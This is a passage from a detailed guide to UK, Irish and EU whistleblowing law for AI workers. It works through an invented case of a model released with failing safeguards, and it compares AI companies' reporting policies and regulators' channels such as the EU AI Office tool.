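Under section 43C of the 1996 Act, a qualifying disclosure to the employer is automatically a protected disclosure. Unlike someone who goes to a regulator, the researcher does not have to believe that the allegations are substantially true. The safest recipient is a manager with authority over the researcher, or a person named in the company's policy. A message to a fellow researcher may not count as telling the employer.

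If the employer has authorised a procedure for reporting to somebody else, such as an outside hotline or the compliance team of an American parent company, section 43C(2) treats a worker who uses that procedure as having told the employer. A worker may also disclose the facts to a lawyer while taking legal advice.

Section 43C also protects a report to a person outside the employer if the worker reasonably believes that person is responsible for the failure. The evaluator can therefore tell the developer directly about the failed safeguards. PIDA then protects the evaluator against retaliation by the testing firm, but the report does not by itself give the evaluator a claim against the developer.

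PIDA does not require an employer to act on a report or to keep it confidential, although the *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* recommends confidentiality. Stricter rules apply in a few sectors, including to some regulated financial firms, but not to AI developers as such. However, if a manager reads a written warning about the 30% failure rate and does nothing, the company will find it harder to argue under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act that it did everything reasonably practicable.

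### The duty to investigate that ministers rejected

In 2025 the House of Lords voted for Amendment 46 to the Employment Rights Bill, which would have created a general duty to investigate. Ministers would have had to make regulations requiring employers to take reasonable steps to investigate disclosures made to them under section 43C, and would have had to publish guidance on those steps. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill*, the duty would have covered employers with at least 50 employees, or with a turnover or balance sheet of £10 million or more. It would also have covered all financial services businesses and others vulnerable to money laundering. The invented developer would have been well above the threshold, but a small testing firm might not have been covered.

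The government rejected the amendment that September, saying it was "inappropriate to make changes in the manner proposed". That objection concerns the method and leaves open whether employers should have to investigate. The law firm thought the rejection conflicted with the bill's general aim of strengthening employees' rights. Supporters of the duty can argue for it again in the current whistleblowing consultation. The duty's value to a researcher with three weeks would depend on whether the guidance made employers deal with urgent reports quickly.

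### Channels and deadlines under the Directive

Article 8 of the Directive requires private companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. Under Article 9, a report then goes through these steps:

1. The company acknowledges the report within seven days of receiving it.
2. An impartial person or department follows it up diligently and stays in contact with the person who made it.
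3. The company gives feedback within three months of the acknowledgement or, if it sent none, within three months of the end of the seven days.

"Feedback" means telling the person who made the report what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company does not have to finish its investigation before giving feedback. In Ireland, a worker can ask in writing for further feedback every three months until the company closes the case.

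Article 16 of the Directive forbids the company to reveal a whistleblower's identity, or anything from which others could deduce it, to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The company may also disclose this information where the law requires it for an official investigation or court proceedings. The Directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, and Irish employers have to follow these up only if they consider it appropriate.

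These deadlines are too slow for the Dublin engineer. If the engineer reports three weeks before the release, the company must acknowledge the report within a week, but it has until about 11 weeks after the release to give feedback. It could meet both deadlines and still release the model without repairing its safeguards. The engineer should therefore put the release date at the top of the report and ask for a decision before then. The duty to follow up "diligently" supports that request, since an investigation that begins after the release cannot prevent the breach.

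### One channel for a whole corporate group

International companies often prefer to run one reporting channel from head office. They argue that a central team has more expertise and is less likely to be friends with the local manager accused in a report. In 2021 the European Commission took the view that Article 8 requires each legal entity with 50 or more workers to have its own channel, so a group may have a central channel only in addition to the local ones. Germany disagreed, and its 2023 statute allows a parent company to run the channel for its subsidiaries as an outside service provider.

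Article 8(6) gives companies with 50 to 249 workers more freedom by letting them share resources for receiving and investigating reports. In the Commission's view, a subsidiary of that size may use its parent's investigators if it keeps its own channel open, informs workers of who will see their reports, lets them insist on local handling and remains responsible for giving feedback.

If the Dublin office is a separate Irish company, it falls within this middle group because it has 120 employees. It must set up its own channel, and failing to do so is a criminal offence in Ireland, but investigators from London may help. Handling a report in Dublin would not achieve much here, since management in London decides on the release. In such cases, the Commission says the subsidiary should ask the worker's permission to pass the report to the part of the corporate group that can solve the problem.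 A worker who refuses can go to an outside authority instead.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report to a manager, human resources, or the legal or compliance team. They can also report anonymously through a hotline that lets the compliance team ask them questions without learning who they are. They may also contact an outside authority without telling OpenAI. The policy has appendices for the EU and Ireland but none for the UK.

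OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. "Misconduct" mainly means breaking the law or company policy. The company aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days, assigns credible allegations to an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society, a broader category than any on PIDA's list. OpenAI sets no deadline for these concerns and promises no formal investigation. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

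How a worker describes the problem can therefore determine what the company does about it. OpenAI lists failure to follow its safety framework as a safety concern, but treats breaking the law on AI safety, or intentionally breaking the company's safety policies, as misconduct. Under a policy like this, the Dublin engineer should report both a danger to patients and a likely breach of Article 55 of the AI Act, because reporting the breach would put the case into the process that has an investigator and a deadline.

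Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit, had sent OpenAI a critique of the earlier version, and OpenAI told it that a revision was already under way. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that the new text wholly or partly addresses eight of its 13 recommendations. It praises the new deadlines, although in the policy they apply only to misconduct. It also finds that Compliance's independence from the legal team and from executives remains unclear, and that staff cannot appeal an outcome they disagree with.

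### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, which it updated in March 2026. The policy covers breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other wrongdoing falls under separate policies, which were still private when the first version appeared. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Staff can report anonymously through an outside provider, and people at research partners and testing organisations seem to be covered too. AIWI was most impressed that Anthropic promised to monitor how well the system works, a promise no other leading AI company had made publicly.

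Google DeepMind staff are covered by the code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet, and by internal policies that outsiders cannot read. In Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Google DeepMind said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to the board or a regulator if it misses a deadline. In the same survey, xAI said its policy covered only violations of the law and set no deadlines. At the end of 2025, none of Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published a full policy.

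The institute also scored eight companies out of ten on the quality of their policies. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) predates the Anthropic and OpenAI documents described above, but it shows where the weaknesses lay:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
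| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The three Chinese companies in the study, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored 0.5 or less overall. The leading American companies scored well on which AI dangers staff could report, but badly on what the company had to do after receiving a report. All eight companies scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days. Google's zero contradicts what Google DeepMind had told the institute, and outsiders cannot check which is right while the policy stays private.

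### What AIWI asks for, and what insiders told it

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign, backed by more than 35 signatories, to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes the full policy, including its deadlines, its appeal process and which rights staff can enforce. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many people complained of retaliation and what share of whistleblowers later left. AIWI argues that none of this reveals trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which Koch declined to name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

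In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI also claimed that several companies' internal policies probably violate the Directive, but it offered the details only in private messages. Others cannot assess the claim without knowing which companies it refers to and which rules they allegedly broke.

AIWI has also interviewed and surveyed people who work or have worked at the leading companies. It reports that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system, and that many suspected a report would be useless or even a trap. One respondent felt uncomfortable asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training.

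AIWI gives no percentages or sample size with these findings, so the quotations show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how many. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may also be unusually worried about their employer. A larger survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. It will not compare the companies, so the London researcher cannot use it to judge whether a particular employer's channel is safe.

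Independent research on a broader group had similar findings. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that many of the AI and software engineers interviewed across technology, finance and other industries could readily identify ethical risks but lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them.

### Safety frameworks and the Code of Practice

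A reporting channel works better if someone independent of the product team has the power to act on a report. Most safety frameworks promise little of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture and board oversight, was 20%. The median for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best governance practices found among its competitors would score 75%, so the low scores do not reflect a lack of workable examples. The scores cover only written commitments, and some companies may do more in practice than they promise.

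The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Its safety chapter, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture. The chapter gives examples of what such a culture looks like:

- Anonymous surveys show that staff know how to raise concerns and are comfortable doing so.
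- Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for example on its website.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

Signatories commit to the culture, and the listed practices are only indicators of it, so a signatory that keeps its policy private has not necessarily broken the Code. But if a signatory has never surveyed its staff or told them about its policy, a worker can ask management what the company is doing instead to meet the commitment.

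### A checklist for judging a policy

Anyone thinking of using an internal channel should read the policy with these questions in mind:

1. *Who receives the report?* The policy should name a person or team, and an alternative if the report is about them. Anthropic's does both.
2. *Is that person independent of the legal team?* A company's lawyers act for the company, and would defend it if the worker later sued. They may also be able to keep discussions of the report out of court as privileged legal advice.
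3. *Can staff report anonymously and still answer questions?* A two-way hotline allows this, but the facts may give the person away. If only four people have seen the test logs, management will have a short list.
4. *Does it cover contractors, outside evaluators and former staff?* OpenAI covers contractors but tells them to go to their own employer first unless the concern is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. Its main text does not list former staff, though the EU appendix does.
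5. *Does it cover risks as well as breaches?* OpenAI's does. By xAI's own account in 2025, its policy did not.
6. *Are there deadlines, and do they apply to safety concerns?* According to AIWI, California's SB 53 requires monthly updates to the person who reported, a commitment missing from OpenAI's policy.
7. *Can the person take the report to the board?* At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee. A worker who thinks Compliance is wrong has no stated right to go there directly.

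The main benefit of a good internal reporting policy is that someone competent is more likely to read the report in time, since even a bad policy does not remove anyone's statutory rights.

### Whether to report internally first

People who want their company to fix a problem have good reasons to report it internally first. Colleagues can correct a mistake before it becomes a public accusation, and nobody has to take confidential material outside. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in 2021 had first reported internally. Companies may also benefit. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The reports may have prevented trouble, or well-run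 companies may both receive more reports and break fewer rules.

The main argument against reporting internally is the risk of retaliation. AIWI also reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the person had first reported internally. If 75% of all whistleblowers start internally, retaliation would be about six times as likely for them as for the rest (95/75 compared with 5/25). But the 75% figure covers only whistleblowers who won awards, so the true ratio could be quite different. Some difference is to be expected, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

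A recent dismissal at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

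The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department. That advice partly reflects American law. The US Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial whistleblower law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer. A worker in London or Dublin is protected as soon as they make a qualifying internal report, so the legal case for bypassing the company is weaker there. There is still a practical reason to bypass it, because a tribunal cannot easily restore a lost career, even if it awards compensation.

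With three weeks left, the researcher and the engineer should probably report internally at once, to the official channel and to whoever can delay the release, and ask for an answer within five working days. That leaves about two weeks to approach a regulator. Neither PIDA nor the Directive requires them to report internally first, and they should go straight to a regulator if the person who would receive the report is hiding the test results, or if a warning would give someone time to delete them.

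The evaluator should tell both the testing firm and the developer, unless the contract between them provides a route for urgent findings. The firm has a commercial reason to soften bad news, so a direct report ensures that the developer receives the actual figure.

### What record to keep

The report should be in writing. If the worker reports in person, they can send the manager a short email the same day to restate the facts and ask the manager to correct any mistakes. In the EU, a company that takes minutes of a meeting with a whistleblower must let the person check, correct and sign them.

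The worker should also keep a dated list of who received the report, when they replied and what they decided. It should include the reference number of any hotline report, since someone who reported anonymously may later have to prove that the report was theirs. Recent appraisals, bonus letters and messages of praise are also worth noting. If the researcher had excellent reviews until November and a poor one in December, the contrast may help show why the company's opinion changed.

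This record should describe the evidence without reproducing it. An investigator or a tribunal can work out what to ask for from the test dates, file names and failure rate. OpenAI treats taking its documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", and a worker who forwards the full logs to a personal account gives the employer a separate reason to dismiss them.

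## Reporting to a regulator

In the invented case, the developer plans to release the model on Monday 7 December. If the researcher and the engineer report internally on 16 November and ask for an answer within five working days, the answer will be due two weeks before the release. The engineer can then report to a European regulator with power over the model. The researcher has to find a British body whose remit covers the danger, because none appears to have a general remit for AI safety.

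### Three conditions in UK law

Once a disclosure qualifies, section 43F of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996) adds three conditions for a report to a regulator:

1. The recipient is a prescribed person.
2. The worker reasonably believes that the matter falls within that person's remit.
3. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.

Section 43F can protect a worker who makes a reasonable mistake about a regulator's remit or the facts, but only if ministers have prescribed the recipient. For example, a worker who reports a data protection breach to Ofcom, the communications regulator, after misreading the regulators' remits may still have protection. The section does not cover a report of the same breach to an expert body that ministers have never prescribed, even if that body was a sensible choice.

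The condition about truth makes reporting to a regulator stricter than telling the employer. A colleague in sales who hears over lunch that the new safeguards failed badly might have reason to ask a manager about it, but could hardly claim to believe a detailed accusation to be substantially true. The researcher has read the test logs and can support the 30% figure. If the researcher's letter also accuses the chief executive of hiding the results to protect a share sale, that allegation needs its own grounds, so it is safer to leave out guesses about motive.

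The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally also required a report to be made in good faith, but Parliament removed that condition in 2013. A regulator cannot confirm in advance that a report is protected. According to *Whistleblowing*, the government's guidance for prescribed persons, only an employment tribunal can decide that.

### Matching an AI concern to a recipient

Ministers set out who can receive disclosures, and on which matters, in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014). The table shows how the Order's entries apply to AI.

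| Example | Recipient | Relevant part of the remit |
|---|---|---|
| A model reveals patients' records from its training data | Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection law |
| A chatbot covered by the Online Safety Act shows children harmful material | Ofcom | Services regulated under that Act |
| A release puts the public in physical danger | Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or the local council | Public health and safety, where people's work creates the danger |
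| Diagnostic software misses tumours | Health Secretary, or the medicines regulator (MHRA) directly | Public health, including the MHRA's work on medical devices |
| A bank uses a model that misleads its customers | Financial Conduct Authority | Conduct of authorised financial firms |
| An insurer's faulty model threatens its solvency | Prudential Regulation Authority | Safety and soundness of banks and insurers |
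| A company sells consumers a chatbot with safeguards it knows do not work | Competition and Markets Authority, or the council's trading standards team | Services that harm consumers' interests; consumer protection law |
| A recruitment tool rejects women because of their sex | Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality and human rights law |
| A talking toy encourages children to play with matches | Business Secretary | Consumer safety |
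| Any of these | Any MP | Any matter in the Order's list |

These remits come from the Order as it stood in April 2026. From 2 June, an amendment added some recipients and changed the remits of others, according to the update history of the government's list, *Whistleblowing*. Anyone about to report should check the current Order.

The danger to hospital patients fits the entries on health and safety best, but it is unclear which body should receive the report. The HSE's entry covers public safety only in the industries and activities where the HSE enforces the law. Regulations from 1998 make local councils responsible for enforcement in most offices instead, and count producing software as an office activity. A warning about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals may therefore need to go to the environmental health team of a London borough.

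The November 2025 version of *Whistleblowing*, the government's plain-language list of recipients, lists public safety as a separate item under the HSE, without the limit in the Order. A researcher who relied on that version would have a good argument that their belief about the HSE's remit was reasonable, but writing to both the HSE and the council would avoid the need to make it. That version also omits the Business Secretary's remit for consumer safety, which the Order includes.

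Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, inspectors from both bodies can prohibit an activity that will involve a risk of serious personal injury. No inspector appears to have used this power to stop the release of an AI model, and a developer would certainly appeal. A council inspector who normally visits kitchens and warehouses would also need expert help to understand the test logs.

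An MP is the safest recipient for a worker who cannot tell which regulator is responsible, because the Order lets any MP, not only the worker's own, receive a report on any listed matter. But MPs are limited to the listed matters, which include danger to the public but may not include a developer's failure to have the copyright policy that the EU AI Act requires.

MPs cannot order a company to delay a release, but they can question ministers and embarrass the company. On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told a Commons committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. A worker who wants a committee's attention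 should write to a named MP on it, because the Order lists members of the Commons but not committees or peers.

A report to any regulator should explain why the matter falls within that regulator's remit. The researcher could write, "I am reporting this to you because our staff's work in preparing this release will put the health and safety of the public at risk." That sentence follows the Order's wording closely and gives a tribunal evidence that the researcher believed the matter fell within the remit.

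### The gap for AI safety

The April 2026 text of the Order does not name the AI Security Institute or any other body for AI safety in general. Many AI researchers would think first of reporting to the Institute, whose staff could quickly understand the logs. The government's notice of the June amendment does not mention AI, and in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers as a gap in British AI regulation, so the amendment is unlikely to have filled that gap.

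The gap follows from how ministers have usually chosen recipients. According to the older official *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, most bodies are on the list because they oversee a sector, often as its regulator. The UK has no AI regulator, and the committee describes the Institute as "not a regulator". But ministers have made exceptions for MPs and the NSPCC, a children's charity, so a recipient does not need the power to punish anyone.

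Ministers could add the Institute by order, without an Act of Parliament. They made this year's amendment, the *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026*, on 28 April, and it took effect on 2 June (UK Parliament, 2026). A similar order could give AI workers an expert body to report to within about five weeks of being made, and the current whistleblowing consultation is an obvious place to ask for such an order.

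A serious objection to listing the Institute is that developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and might give it less if their own staff could report them to it. The Institute also has no general power to stop a release. Yet the committee points out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. An insider's report would be most useful in such a disagreement, and ministers could reassure companies by having a separate team receive reports. The case for listing the Institute will become stronger if Parliament passes the proposed powers to inspect AI companies.

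Until then, a London researcher who sends the test results straight to the Institute will normally have to meet PIDA's stricter conditions for wider disclosure, as if the recipient were a journalist. A company can change this for its own staff by authorising them, in its whistleblowing procedure, to report to the Institute. Section 43C(2) then treats such a report as made to the employer, and the conditions in section 43F do not apply. A policy that only mentions that employees are free to contact the authorities may be too vague to count as such a procedure.

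The researcher can also reach the Institute indirectly by asking an MP or a regulator to consult its experts. PIDA would cover the researcher's report to the MP or regulator.

### What a British regulator must do

PIDA does not require prescribed persons to acknowledge a report, investigate it or reply by a set date. The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing*, advises them to take concerns seriously and to show that they have given each disclosure reasonable consideration. The regulator's response depends on its powers, priorities and staff.

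*The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2017) give most prescribed persons their main duty, which is to publish an annual report on the disclosures that workers have made to them. The report covers the 12 months to 31 March and must appear within six months of that date. It gives the number of disclosures, the number on which the prescribed person decided to take further action, and a summary of that action.

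If the researcher writes to the HSE in November 2026, the public may therefore see the disclosure only as part of a total published in September 2027, nearly ten months after the release. Readers should interpret the figures carefully, because "further action" can mean forwarding a disclosure to another body. MPs and government ministers do not have to publish a report. The researcher should put the release date in the subject line, phone to check that someone has read the message, and ask who will decide what to do.

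### Legal advice as a protected channel

Before choosing a regulator, the researcher can take the problem to a lawyer. Section 43D of the 1996 Act protects a qualifying disclosure that a worker makes "in the course of obtaining legal advice". The lawyer does not have to be a prescribed person, and the worker does not have to believe that every allegation is substantially true, so this is the easiest outside disclosure to protect. It is also a good way to find out whether the evidence is strong enough for a regulator.

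Telling a lawyer does not alert anyone who could stop the release, since the lawyer owes the client a duty of confidence. Section 43B(4) also denies whistleblower protection to a lawyer who discloses the client's privileged information. The researcher should choose a lawyer independent of the company. A chat with a solicitor friend may not count as obtaining legal advice, so it helps to agree in writing that the meeting is for that purpose.

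In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI offers to connect AI insiders with lawyers who work for free, and tells them to get legal advice before they contact a regulator. With three weeks to go, the researcher should allow only a day or two for getting advice. A government tester needs to be more careful, because section 43D does not authorise an official to show a lawyer material that the Official Secrets Act protects.

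### External reporting under the Directive

The Dublin engineer has an easier choice of recipient. Article 10 of the Directive lets a person report to an outside authority without reporting internally first. Governments must encourage people to use internal channels where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but nobody loses protection by going to the authority first.

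The Directive also imposes duties on the authority that a British regulator does not have under PIDA. The authority must:

- acknowledge the report within seven days, unless the person asks it not to or an acknowledgement could expose them;
- follow the report up diligently;
- give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases;
- forward the report to the right authority if the matter is outside its own powers, and inform the person that it has done so.

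National law may let the authority close a case that is clearly minor, and the authority may deal with the most serious reports first when it receives many. A report about attacks on hospitals should therefore get priority. But a three-month wait is as slow for a report to the authority as it is for one made inside the company.

The duty to forward reports protects workers who report to the wrong authority. Ireland goes further with a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who can take reports from workers unsure which authority is responsible and pass them to the right one. The London researcher has no equivalent, although an MP can do some of the same work.

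The right authority for the engineer is probably the AI Office, which enforces the Article 55 duties. The Commission can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office also supervises two kinds of AI system: those whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and those inside very large platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some regulated products. National authorities supervise most other systems, so an employee of a small Berlin company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model would normally report to a German authority.

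Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report to national authorities. The AI Office cannot enforce that protection by ordering an Irish company to reinstate an engineer. The engineer would need an order from an Irish tribunal or court, and would have to rely on section 7B of the Irish Act, which refers to an apparently outdated version of the Directive.

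### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. That covers employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and members of management bodies. Former staff are also covered, and Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) expressly mentions them. An evaluator from an outside testing firm should therefore be eligible.

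The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. According to the launch wording quoted by AIWI, the AI Office welcomes information on breaches of the AI Act and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive still requires a breach of a covered EU rule, though a worker might reasonably take this wording to mean that the law protects all such reports.

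A report through the tool works like this:

1. The person writes in any official EU language, with or without a name, and can attach documents.
2. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days.
3. Within 14 working days it tells the person whether it has the power to handle the case.
4. The person uses a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions, and can stay anonymous throughout.
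5. Feedback on what the AI Office has done arrives within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Based on the response times Pingen gives, if the engineer reports to the AI Office on 16 November, the decision on competence is due by Friday 4 December, the last working day before the release. If the engineer waits until 23 November for the company's answer, the decision is not due until 11 December, four days after the model goes on sale. The AI Office may act sooner, and the engineer should ask it to in the report, but its timetable is a good reason to report to the AI Office and the company on the same day.

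According to AIWI, three designated members of staff receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The AI Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities, which AIWI calls unprecedented for an EU body. AIWI helped draft the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

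The engineer should use a personal device and leave out details that only one person knows, unless the AI Office needs them. If the company identifies the engineer anyway, the Directive still protects someone who first reported anonymously, provided they met its other conditions. The engineer will then need to prove that they wrote the report, so they should keep the login details for the inbox.

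The tool has been open for a year, but the European Commission's page on it gives no figures for reports, investigations or results. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether AI workers trust the tool or whether the AI Office meets its deadlines. A yearly count like the one British regulators publish would partly answer these questions without exposing anyone.

### The two complaint channels

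The AI Office also has two other channels with similar names, so an insider could easily pick the wrong one. The details below come from the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* and *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, and from PPC Land.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaints tool | Downstream channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with a professional connection to the provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model |
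| General-purpose model duties (Articles 53 to 55) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous | Yes | No | No |
| Format | Online form with a secure inbox | Online form | Signed form sent by email |

Using the complaints tool would reveal the engineer's name to the AI Office, and the tool would not cover the main allegation. The downstream channel is also unsuitable for anyone who needs secrecy. PPC Land notes that the accused company can obtain access to the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case.

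None of the three channels suits the evaluator's employer, the testing firm. The whistleblower tool is for individuals, the complaints tool does not cover Article 55, and the firm can use the downstream channel only if it builds an AI system on the model. The firm can still write to the AI Office by ordinary means. But the AI Office has a procedure for reports from a named evaluator, and such a report also helps to protect the firm under the Directive.

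### A report from London to Brussels

The AI Office may be the body best placed to stop the release in the EU, so the London researcher might also want to use the tool. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU can use it, and gives the example of an employee in California. The report is relevant to the AI Office wherever the researcher works, because the developer is about to sell the model in the EU.

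A researcher employed in London who reports to the EU's AI Office would be taking a legal risk under both systems. The Directive does not normally cover London employees, even when they report to an EU body. The AI Office is not on the April 2026 list of UK prescribed persons, so the report would not meet section 43F. It could still be a protected disclosure, but only if it met PIDA's stricter conditions for wider disclosure. An earlier report to the employer can help to meet those conditions.

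PIDA treats a breach of the EU AI Act as a wrong that a London worker can report, but oddly makes it hard to report the breach to the authority that enforces the rule. Ministers could fix this by adding the AI Office to the Order, which has listed an EU body before. The government's guidance for prescribed persons still exempts the European Securities and Markets Authority from annual reporting, apparently a remnant from when it was on the list.

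A real employment connection with the EU could give a person whistleblower protection under EU law. AIWI says this protection is available where EU law governs the person's contract, but the place of work usually matters more than a clause in the contract. A researcher who works four days a week in Dublin and one in London probably has Irish protection, while a researcher who flies to Dublin for a two-day workshop almost certainly does not.

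A London researcher without such a connection has safer ways to get the information to Brussels:

- *Through an MP or regulator.* The researcher reports the public danger under section 43F and asks the recipient to alert the AI Office. The recipient may refuse or take too long.
- *Through the employer's procedure.* If the company's policy authorises staff in London to report to the AI Office, the report counts as one to the employer.
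- *Through the Dublin engineer.* The engineer has read the same logs and can report on them independently, with the protection of Irish law.

A fourth option is to report anonymously and directly to the AI Office, but the researcher may have no legal protection if their identity is revealed. Reporting to American authorities carries the same risk. The SEC accepts reports from abroad, but like the AI Office it is not a UK prescribed person, so being eligible to report under American rules does not protect the researcher's job in London.

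The engineer would have the opposite problem if they wrote to the HSE in Britain, which is neither an EU body nor an Irish authority. They should instead report to an Irish or EU authority and let officials there contact their British colleagues.

### The choices in the invented case

The London researcher should see an independent lawyer at once and send the internal report without waiting for the appointment. If management has not agreed to a delay by 23 November, the researcher can send the same facts to an MP, the HSE and the council. PIDA does not limit the number of recipients, and each report is assessed separately. The MP most clearly qualifies as a recipient under section 43F and is the most likely to get a minister or the AI Security Institute to look at the logs within two weeks, but none of the three recipients has to act.

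The Dublin engineer should use the AI Office's tool on 16 November to report the likely breach of Article 55. It would also be sensible to tell the Irish Protected Disclosures Commissioner about the danger to patients. The second report relies on Ireland's own list of wrongs, so it would still be protected if the company won the argument about the outdated definition in section 7B.

The evaluator's choice depends on where the work took place and which law governs the job. If the evaluator works in London, PIDA protects them from retaliation by the testing firm for a report to an MP or the council, but usually not from retaliation by the developer. They can also use the AI Office's tool, but they have the same gap in protection as the researcher. If the evaluator works in Ireland for a firm that tests the Dublin office's models, Irish law protects them from retaliation by both companies for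 a report to the AI Office. Before the evaluator reports, a lawyer should check what the contracts allow them to reveal.

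## Going public, and using confidential documents

By Monday 30 November, a week before the release, the London researcher may have told management, an MP, the HSE and the council without getting the release delayed. A newspaper story might achieve that within a day. British and EU law protect some people who go to the press, but the conditions are stricter than for a report to a regulator.

### The British conditions for telling the press

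A journalist, a campaign group and the readers of a social media post all count as wider recipients under PIDA. Section 43G, as set out in *Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA* (1996), protects a qualifying disclosure to any of them on four conditions:

1. The worker reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
2. The worker does not make the disclosure for personal gain.
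3. At least one of three triggers applies.
4. It is reasonable to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

The triggers are:

- **Feared reprisal.** The worker reasonably believes that the employer will punish them if they tell it or a prescribed person.
- **Feared loss of evidence.** The worker reasonably believes that telling the employer is likely to lead someone to hide or destroy the evidence. This trigger is available only if ministers have prescribed nobody for the matter.
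- **An earlier report.** The worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person.

The researcher's internal report of 16 November satisfies the last of these triggers, and section 43G sets no waiting period. When speaking to a journalist, the researcher may add what the company did in response, but a new allegation about child safety would have to meet one of the triggers separately. Fear of reprisal is harder to rely on because the worker must believe that the employer "will" retaliate, not that it might. The trigger about evidence applies only when there is no prescribed person to report to, so it is almost useless for a danger to the public, which can be reported to any MP as a prescribed person.

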